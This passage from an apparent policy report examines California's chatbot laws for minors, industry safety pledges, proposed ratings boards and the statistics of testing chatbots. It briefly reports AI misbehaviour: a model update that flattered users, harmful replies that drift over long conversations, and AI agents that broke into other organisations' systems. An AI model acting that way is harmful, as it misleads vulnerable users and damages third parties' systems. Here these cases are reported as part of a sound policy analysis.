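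The industry's objection to the wording was reasonable, because a language model can produce a harmful reply that nobody intended, and it is very hard to show that it never will. But AB 1064 defined companion chatbots more narrowly than SB 243 did, as those that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A company could arguably have switched off one of those features for minors and kept offering them help with homework.

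Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* reported that the veto followed weeks of lobbying. Newsom also committed to working with legislators on a new bill the following year, so the companies had good reason to expect a law and about a year to influence it.

### Two ballot measures become one

Californians can also pass laws by popular vote if enough voters sign a petition. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, filed a ballot measure with similar provisions that October. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243, which was already law. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI could therefore defeat the stricter measure without persuading voters to reject it, as long as more of them approved its own.

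On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have made companies estimate users' ages, banned advertising targeted at children, and prohibited chatbots from simulating romance with minors or claiming to be sentient. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. According to a report republished by MEXC, it also gave up a clause that would have let families sue large AI companies, and OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on getting the measure onto the ballot.

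The joint measure was stricter than SB 243 on age checks and audits but offered families less. The law that eventually passed combined parts of both:

| | SB 243 (2025) | Joint ballot measure (January 2026) | SB 1119 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | None; duties to minors apply if the company knows the user's age | Companies estimate each user's age range | Companies use an age signal from the device or app store, or protect every user as a child |
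| Independent audits | None | Required, with risks reported to the attorney general | Required every two years, with the first by 2029 |
| Public enforcement | No specific penalty | Attorney general | Fines of up to $15,000 per affected child |
| Families' right to sue | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Dropped from Common Sense Media's version | Actual losses, if the child suffered actual harm |

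Critics thought the joint measure protected OpenAI. Two California advocacy groups wrote to legislators that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. They also objected that its focus on "severe harms" left out emotional distress. John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the other organisations that had worked on AB 1064 (LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*).

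Bennett's strongest objection was that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to amend the measure, even if new dangers appeared a year later. Padilla had made a similar point in January. A moderate law that legislators could not easily tighten might have been worth far more than $10 million to a company that expected public opinion to keep moving against it.

In a Common Sense Media announcement, the group's head, James Steyer, called the measure the strongest of its kind in the country and said the group would "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". This was a reasonable strategy after a veto, since a governor cannot veto a ballot measure. The group could also use the measure to put pressure on legislators. Bennett replied that people who want a bargaining position usually start by asking for more than they expect to get, whereas Common Sense Media had made its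 concessions before the legislature was involved.

More than two dozen organisations later asked OpenAI to withdraw, Decrypt reported. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and the dispute returned to the legislature. Legislators still used the joint measure's framework for SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

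### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), first requires a company to find out which users are children. The company can rely on a signal from the user's device or app store, which a parent sets up under another California law. This avoids asking every adult for an identity document but depends on parents configuring the device correctly. A company that prefers not to determine ages must give all its users the protections for children.

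Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating
- expressing romantic interest in a child, or claiming to be human or capable of emotion
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
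- discouraging a child from taking breaks or telling an adult about a safety concern
- praising a child out of proportion to the context.

"Reasonable measures" is a much easier standard to meet than AB 1064's. Under the vetoed bill, one harmful reply would have been strong evidence that a chatbot was capable of causing harm, but it doesn't prove that the company's precautions were unreasonable. This change addresses the industry's best objection to the bill. It also leaves courts to decide how often a chatbot may fail before a company's measures count as unreasonable, because the law sets no minimum compliance rate.

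By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots, and push notifications are off. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked. A teenager who reaches one company's daily limit can still switch to another company's chatbot.

#### Parental alerts

*A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists notice to a parent among the law's requirements when a child faces a credible threat of imminent self-harm. But the law requires a company that identifies such a threat to alert a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, or do both, so the company can comply without telling the parent. An alert is compulsory, where practicable, only once the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations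 with the chatbot.

The choice is defensible when the parents themselves are the danger, and the law does not require an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. But parents who have linked an account would reasonably expect to be told about an emergency. OpenAI already promises to notify parents in some high-risk situations, so its voluntary commitment goes further than the law on this point.

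#### Fines, lawsuits and incident reports

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, and they do not have to show that anybody was hurt. If a company negligently left notifications on for 100,000 Californian children, it could owe up to $500 million.

Under SB 1119, families can sue only over certain duties, including the crisis protocol, default settings and harmful replies, and only if a violation caused the child actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. A parent who discovers that a chatbot has been flirting with a 14-year-old may have no claim unless the child suffered serious distress or other actual harm as a result.

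Each company must also let outsiders report incidents to it, and the attorney general must set up a complaints system by 2028. An earlier version of the bill would have helped researchers notice repeated failures by letting people see other reports made to a company, but the final text leaves this out.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties to users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminders. The new duties begin in July 2027, but the bill does not delay the repeal. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old protections for minors appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin. The suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force.

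### What changed during the negotiations

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, negotiated with the bill's authors, Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", reports Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. The talks were private, but two versions of the bill show what changed over the summer:

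| | Bill as amended on 25 June | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Independent audit | Every year | Every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Full audit report | Goes to the attorney general, who may share it with researchers | Attorney general can request it for cause; the public gets a summary |
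| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable in an emergency, or a helpline connection instead |
| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual; punitive damages no longer mentioned |
| Push notifications | Off at certain hours | Off by default at all hours |
| Romantic interest in a child | Not specifically covered | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

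Several of these changes match the industry's requests. In April a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) had objected to annual risk assessments, punitive damages and sharing audit reports with researchers. It said audits under European law had cost companies millions of dollars and kept them under continuous audit. The exemption helps startups, which had also complained about the cost. A service as small as Character.AI could reopen chat to teenagers without facing an audit until 2032.

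But the last two rows of the table became stricter. Child safety groups had asked California to borrow from a bill that New York legislators had recently passed, which built on AB 1064. The committee suggested that Padilla align his bill with New York's. The final text adds bans on romance, on claims of a special relationship and on encouraging emotional reliance. The coalition had also called the definition of emotional harm "incredibly difficult to interpret", but legislators kept nearly all of it.

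The last amendments, made on 28 August, three days before the final votes, narrowed families' right to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak with Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and nobody has shown that Altman caused the changes. The bill then passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

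### Services that exclude minors

Companies that do not allow users under 18 are exempt from most of the law. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude is for adults only, must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can fine it if it fails. It is exempt from the requirements for parental controls, time limits, risk assessments and child safety audits. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of complying, which slightly overstates the exemption.

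Exempting services without children from parental controls makes some sense, but a 15-year-old whom the company mistakes for an adult gets none of the new protections, and no outside auditor checks how many such users there are. The exemption also encourages companies to exclude minors, the outcome Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid. However, companies now have a workable alternative to exclusion, and OpenAI evidently prefers it.

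### Which duties began as voluntary features

Much of SB 1119 describes things that companies were already doing, or said they were. By January 2026, OpenAI had parental controls, alerts, age prediction and published rules against romance with minors. The committee's analysis lists similar steps by other companies. For example, Meta offered daily time limits for its chatbots, and xAI gave its Grok chatbot a children's mode that parents could lock with a PIN.

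In a letter dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) urged Newsom to sign the bill and matched several of its requirements to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had launched ten days earlier. Complying with such a law costs less for a company that already has some of the required protections than for a competitor starting from nothing. The law also prevents the competitor from attracting teenagers by leaving the protections out. CBS hoped the family viewing hour would solve the same free-rider problem.

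Other duties were newer. The letter supported independent audits but did not mention any existing audit of ChatGPT for Teens. The letter's list of provisions that OpenAI supports did not include the default two-hour limit, the fines or the right to sue. The law also requires companies to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, and to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

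Chatbot memory was a point of conflict. The June version would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. That is plausible, since a month of sad messages is a stronger warning sign than one. But memory can also make a companion seem more attached to its user, and OpenAI had said that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In the final law, memory is off by default for children under 16, but companies can leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add guardrails.

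The audits may not show whether these features work. Auditors must report whether a company has established and followed policies that comply with the law, and describe how the company tested its precautions. The law does not require auditors to run their own tests like Common Sense Media's. A company could follow a well-documented crisis policy while its chatbot still failed to name a hotline in many conversations that called for one.

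### Why the companies accepted a law

One explanation is that the companies' voluntary measures had not satisfied legislators. When two committees advanced the bills in April 2026, Bauer-Kahan said that "not a single one" of the companies had been held accountable for its failures (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). By then OpenAI had offered parental controls for seven months and Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors. Neither step stopped the bills, and no senator voted against SB 1119. The committee's analysis listed the companies' new features but did not measure whether they worked. Deaths and lawsuits seem to have influenced legislators more than any compliance rate.

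The other explanation is that the companies accepted a law so that they could influence what it said. OpenAI's record supports this. In 2025 it favoured federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed state AI laws. OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure that would have changed little, joined a stricter one that did not let families sue, and finally helped negotiate SB 1119. At each stage it accepted more regulation than before, but only when the likely alternative was worse for the company.

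The economic model of self-regulation is consistent with both explanations. Once a law is nearly certain to pass, a company gains more from amendments that make it cheaper to comply with than from a pledge that makes it slightly less likely to pass. If a law would cost a company 100 million dollars a year and has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a pledge that lowers the chance to 90 per cent saves an expected 5 million dollars a year, while amendments that cut the law's cost by a fifth save an expected 19 million.

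The failure of voluntary action probably explains why the companies negotiated, and their influence helps explain the details of the law. But California's legislators wrote the duties themselves and let the companies argue over them, whereas Congress in 1996 let television companies design their own ratings. If the companies had written the California law, it would hardly include fines for each affected child or a default time limit on their product.

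Courts could still strike down the law. While legislators considered SB 243, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring a protocol for suicidal content regulates speech based on its subject and must pass strict scrutiny. The committee's staff replied that a machine has no free speech rights and that no person chooses the exact words a language model produces. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions. Scholars who accept this distinction concede that it is hard to apply when people carefully shape a model to express their views. The rule against excessive praise is probably easier to challenge than the audit requirement, because it depends on what the chatbot says.

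Congress could also override the law. OpenAI based its support for SB 1119 partly on "the absence of federal action" (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). A national law could extend similar protections to children in every state, or replace California's with weaker ones. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 does not prevent it from lobbying for a weaker national law.

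## Industry-wide AI pledges and the bodies that check them

Most promises about chatbots and minors have come from individual companies. AI companies have also signed joint pledges, at the White House in 2023 and again in September 2026, and some organisations want a ratings board for chatbots similar to those for films and games. A joint standard could stop teenagers from moving to the company with the fewest restrictions. But someone has to check whether companies meet the standard, and a chatbot is much harder to test than a film.

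### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to let both staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to report publicly on what their models could do and where they fell short.

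The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover a companion chatbot that ran on an older model. Character.AI was also not among the 16 signatories.

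In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the companies had kept their commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each question on which the researchers found adequate evidence.

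OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic scored 80.0 per cent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) They averaged 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because a company has to publicise a reward for anyone to claim it. They did best on helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2 per cent, but half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and got those points automatically.

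The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. The forum may have helped them, but companies that already took safety more seriously may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar self-selection among the first seven signatories, which scored well above the next eight. The study can't show that the commitments changed what any company did. For example, every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but most would have reported them anyway to attract customers.

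### Scoring companies on their own documents

A zero in this study meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that the company had broken it. The companies had never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some had good reasons not to, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

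In other respects the scoring was generous. One of the 30 questions was whether a company took steps to protect children, because the signatories had committed "generally" to doing so. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step and did not subtract points for conduct that undermined that protection. They doubted whether commitments this vague mean much.

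The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. Two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so the wording evidently left a lot of room for judgement. The researchers settled the rest by discussion. Each question was worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single disputed answer could erase OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, but not the much larger gap between OpenAI and Apple.

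OpenAI's score is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats a suicidal 14-year-old, because it is based on documents published before 2025 and a company could earn the only point about children without testing a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. These reports would take little work and would let outsiders distinguish companies that have not acted from those that have acted without publishing anything about it.

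### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and 73 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

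Under the agreement, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

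*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four points without mentioning minors or users in crisis. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's reference to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" would let a company add suicide prevention to the list, but nothing obliges it to.

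| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Main subjects | Red-teaming, security, labelling of AI content, public reporting, research | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight |
| Children | A general commitment to "protecting children" | Not mentioned in the four points |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody | An auditor or evaluator that each company engages |
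| Penalty for a breach | None | None announced |

The audit is the main improvement since 2023. However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company aimed to catch half of all dangerous requests and did so, its controls would be operating as intended. The European Commission's researchers had a similar problem in 2009, when they checked social networks against declarations the networks had written themselves.

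The agreement originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted some in December. They are to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had examined a model.

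Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The omission matters because the FTC could bring a case like the one over *Grand Theft Auto* against a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one.

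The threat of a federal law was also weak, because Trump opposes one and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked. The signatories also had ties to the president who would judge their progress. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. That is a reason to want someone other than the president to review the audits, though it doesn't show that the donation bought lenient terms.

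*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open. More pledges have followed. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted ten principles drafted by a British foundation after a meeting with King Charles III.

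### A ratings board for chatbots

The closest equivalent of the ESRB for chatbots comes from BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses. One of its units, which has overseen advertising to children under 13 since 1974, formed an AI working group with leading brands and published a guide to the risks generative AI poses to children. BBB National Programs then moved the group to its Center for Industry Self-Regulation and expanded the group's work to cover teenagers and companion chatbots.

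Mary Engle, one of the organisation's executives, announced the chatbot initiative soon after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. In *AI Chatbot Companions*, she argued that such steps by single companies "are not enough", because children can evade parental controls, open new accounts or switch apps. Shared standards would address app-switching if enough companies joined, but would not stop children from evading controls or opening new accounts.

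The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* seeks chatbot developers, consumer brands, mental health professionals and advocacy groups as members. It lists risks such as sexual roleplay, compulsive use and unhealthy attachment, and invites interested companies to arrange a phone call. It names no participating companies and includes no draft standards, tests or penalties. By comparison, the ESRB, the video game industry's rating board, opened nine months after the senators' first hearing on video games.

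The different threats the two industries faced may partly explain the difference in speed. Game companies could stop the senators' bill by acting themselves, but chatbot companies face many state laws that no industry scheme can remove. In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Protzmann, who leads the initiative, describes how these laws differ. Oregon lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while Georgia allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. She expects these differences to push companies towards uniform standards for young users. On this view, an industry code would mainly help companies comply with the law.

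The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026) gives another reason for a code: chatbot laws may not survive First Amendment challenges. But if companies think courts will strike down the laws, they have less reason to accept a demanding code.

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran a proposal modelled more directly on film ratings. Developers could volunteer their systems for evaluation by a third party, which would assign labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate" using public criteria. A council of large and small developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics would govern the scheme. Members would serve limited, staggered terms to make capture less likely. State attorneys general could sue companies that falsified a rating and also monitor the rating body.

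These are better safeguards than the film industry has. The proposal borrows from the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and requires agreement among its industry, environmental and community members. Developers would struggle to outvote everyone else on such a council, whereas studios and cinema chains hold most of the seats on the film appeals board.

The explanation of why film ratings worked is weaker. The author credits public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations. Those probably helped, but so did enforcement by cinemas and the trademark on the rating symbols. One model the author suggests is the council that writes security standards for payment cards. Merchants follow those standards largely because they could otherwise lose the ability to take cards. The proposal includes no business that would refuse an unrated chatbot.

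A label also suits a narrow product better than a general one. A parent can understand what "child-safe" means on a maths tutor that discusses nothing else, but on a general chatbot the label would have to cover everything from homework to a friend's overdose.

### Industry standards or a legal duty

Supporters of industry standards worry most about the cost of conflicting laws. The ProMarket proposal gives the example of two states that both require companion chatbots for children to be factually accurate but disagree about what is accurate on sexual identity or faith. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but the average startup, which spends about $55,000 a month in total, may not be able to. A voluntary standard can also change as quickly as the models do, while a law passed after a scandal tends to stay in force even if it is badly designed.

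Legislators could instead hold companies legally responsible for the results, without deciding in advance how a chatbot should answer each question. Under a legal duty of care, a company must take reasonable precautions against harm it could foresee, and people it harms through carelessness can sue. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued after the White House signing that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

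A duty of care gives companies a reason to look for harms that no industry code covers. But courts work slowly, and mostly after someone has been hurt. They must also decide whether a chatbot caused the injury, which is especially difficult with suicide. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from talking to teenagers about distress at all, which would be worse for those who have nobody else to ask.

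The two approaches can work together. American courts generally treat an industry's standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but they don't treat compliance as a complete defence. A company that ignored a good chatbot code would risk losing in court, which would give the code some of the force it lacks. The proposal in ProMarket goes further, suggesting that a rating could reduce a company's liability. That would encourage companies to join, but if the tests behind the rating were weak, it could keep an injured child from getting compensation.

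### Who pays the checkers

The obvious candidates to pay for chatbot tests all have interests of their own. Under the Joint Commitment, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can choose the firm it expects to be most lenient. Film studios also pay for their ratings, but they can't choose their rater.

Under Meta's settlement with the states, a committee of attorneys general helps select the auditor, so the company paying for the audit does not make the choice alone. The industry could set up a similar arrangement without a lawsuit. Companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their number of users, and an outside body could assign the testers and decide when they test again.

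Independent testers also need money, and some of it can come from the companies they test. The Youth AI Safety Institute published damaging results about ChatGPT even though its parent, Common Sense Media, takes money from OpenAI. The institute also used a fixed pass mark and decided in advance which prompts needed a referral. Both protect against favouritism because they would be hard to change afterwards to please a donor.

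These protections don't cover the choice of what to test. A tester with industry funding could examine a donor's product less often than a rival's, or leave out the feature most likely to fail, and every published figure would still be accurate. A public schedule of tests, fixed before the funding arrives, would help, as would a rule that donors may correct factual errors in a draft but can't delay publication.

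Campaign groups have the opposite problem because they have a reason to look for failures. The FTC's surveys of game shops avoided both problems, because the public paid for them and the FTC published the results whether or not they embarrassed the industry.

### Why a chatbot is harder to rate than a film

A film's raters watch exactly what the audience will see. A chatbot composes each reply by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a range of likely ones, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore get a good answer one day and a bad one the next, even if nobody has changed the chatbot. Games vary too, but their developers write most of the possible scenes in advance and can show raters the most extreme ones, whereas nobody has a list of the most extreme things a chatbot might write.

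A chatbot's replies can also drift over a long conversation, because each one depends on what came before. A user who spends two hours describing a hopeless situation may get replies that the chatbot would never have given at the start. OpenAI has acknowledged this weakness, and testers found it in Character.AI's therapy characters. If each reply had a steady 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 replies would contain at least one harmful reply about 39 per cent of the time. With drift, the risk of each reply would also grow as the conversation went on. A test that scores one reply to one message would miss this.

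A rating can also go out of date quickly, because an AI company can alter a model or its filters overnight. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and began withdrawing it three days later, before most testers could have written a report. A rating would have to apply to a particular version and lapse after a substantial change, and someone would have to decide which changes count as substantial.

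Chats are also private, like Instagram feeds, so outsiders would seldom notice a rater's mistakes. A chatbot with memory may behave differently with a lonely teenager it has talked to for months than with a tester's new account. Publishing real conversations would solve this problem for researchers, but exposing the teenager's private chats would be much worse.

Finally, the company may have misjudged a user's age. Raters would therefore need to measure separately how well the chatbot treats users the company identifies as minors and how many minors the company identifies.

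### What a few hundred tests can prove

Since nobody can check every reply, a chatbot rating has to rest on a sample. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent tests and finds no failures. The true failure rate need not be zero. If the chatbot failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through all 300 tests without a failure would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests:

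| Independent tests, all passed | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on the type of failure and how many people use the product. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A 1 per cent failure rate among them would affect 12,000 people a week.

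Most chatbots do fail some tests, and the question is then how precise the measured rate is. Take an illustrative test in which 200 chats call for a crisis referral and the chatbot gives one in 146 of them, a compliance rate of 73 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives

0.73 ± 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 200) = 0.73 ± 0.06

so the true rate is probably between about 67 and 79 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the chatbot falls far short of a 95 per cent standard. It isn't precise enough to rank it below a rival that scored 77 per cent. To narrow the margin to 2 points either way, the tester would need about 1,900 chats.

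#### Repeated prompts

The calculation assumes that each chat is a separate piece of evidence. But testers often save time by writing a few scenarios and sending each one many times, and the chatbot will tend to respond to every copy in the same way. If it misses a vague hint about pills once, it will probably miss it again.

If the 200 chats came from 20 scenarios, each sent ten times, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, statisticians would divide the number of chats by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 200 chats would then give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 59 to 87 per cent. In the extreme case, where the chatbot always treats a given prompt the same way, 300 passes from 30 prompts count as only 30 tests, so the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

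Sending a chatbot the same prompt a hundred times is still useful because it shows how consistently the chatbot handles that situation, which matters a great deal if the situation is a suicide threat. The results don't cover situations the tester didn't think of.

#### Test prompts and real users

A larger sample doesn't help if the test prompts differ from what teenagers write. If a chatbot gives a referral to 90 per cent of users who say outright that they want to die, but to only 40 per cent of those who hint at it, a test with equal numbers of both would report 65 per cent. If nine in ten distressed teenagers only hint, the rate in real use would be 45 per cent. Adding a million prompts to the test, still split equally, would leave its result at 65.

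Only the company can estimate the real proportions, and even its estimates are uncertain because it can't count the hints its systems miss. An auditor with access to the company's records could draw a random sample of teenagers' conversations, remove the names and ask clinicians to judge the replies. The sample would have to include conversations the company's filters had not flagged, since those would contain the missed cases. This would be intrusive and would require strict limits on who could read the chats and how long they could keep them.

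Testers also have to decide how much to publish. If they release all their prompts, outsiders can check their judgement, but companies can train the next model to pass those prompts. A company that fails has no way to dispute the result if every prompt is secret. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring rules and some of the prompts, keep the rest secret and replace them regularly.

### Could app stores act as gatekeepers?

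Even an accurate rating protects few children unless some business acts on it. Apple and Google are the obvious candidates, because they distribute chatbot apps, display age ratings and offer parental controls. Their app stores will also be able to tell chatbot companies in California which users are children. But the stores failed to enforce their own rules on loot boxes, and removing a popular chatbot would lose them more goodwill than removing a game. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it makes its own chatbot. If it removed a competitor's chatbot for failing a safety test, the competitor would suspect its motives and might well sue.

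A less drastic option would be for the stores to block an unrated or failing chatbot only on children's accounts. A store would then keep its adult customers, as the game shops did. This seems much more likely than outright removal. Its main weakness is that a teenager who can't install a chatbot can usually open its website instead, whereas a child turned away by a game shop had to find another shop. The block would need to cover the browser too, which a phone's parental controls can do if a parent switches them on.

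Companies that supply AI models could also act as gatekeepers. Many small companion apps pay to use a larger company's model instead of training their own. The supplier could require these apps to pass an outside test before serving minors, and cut off those that failed, much as console makers refuse to license unrated games. An app could avoid the test by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, so a companion app might lose little by switching.
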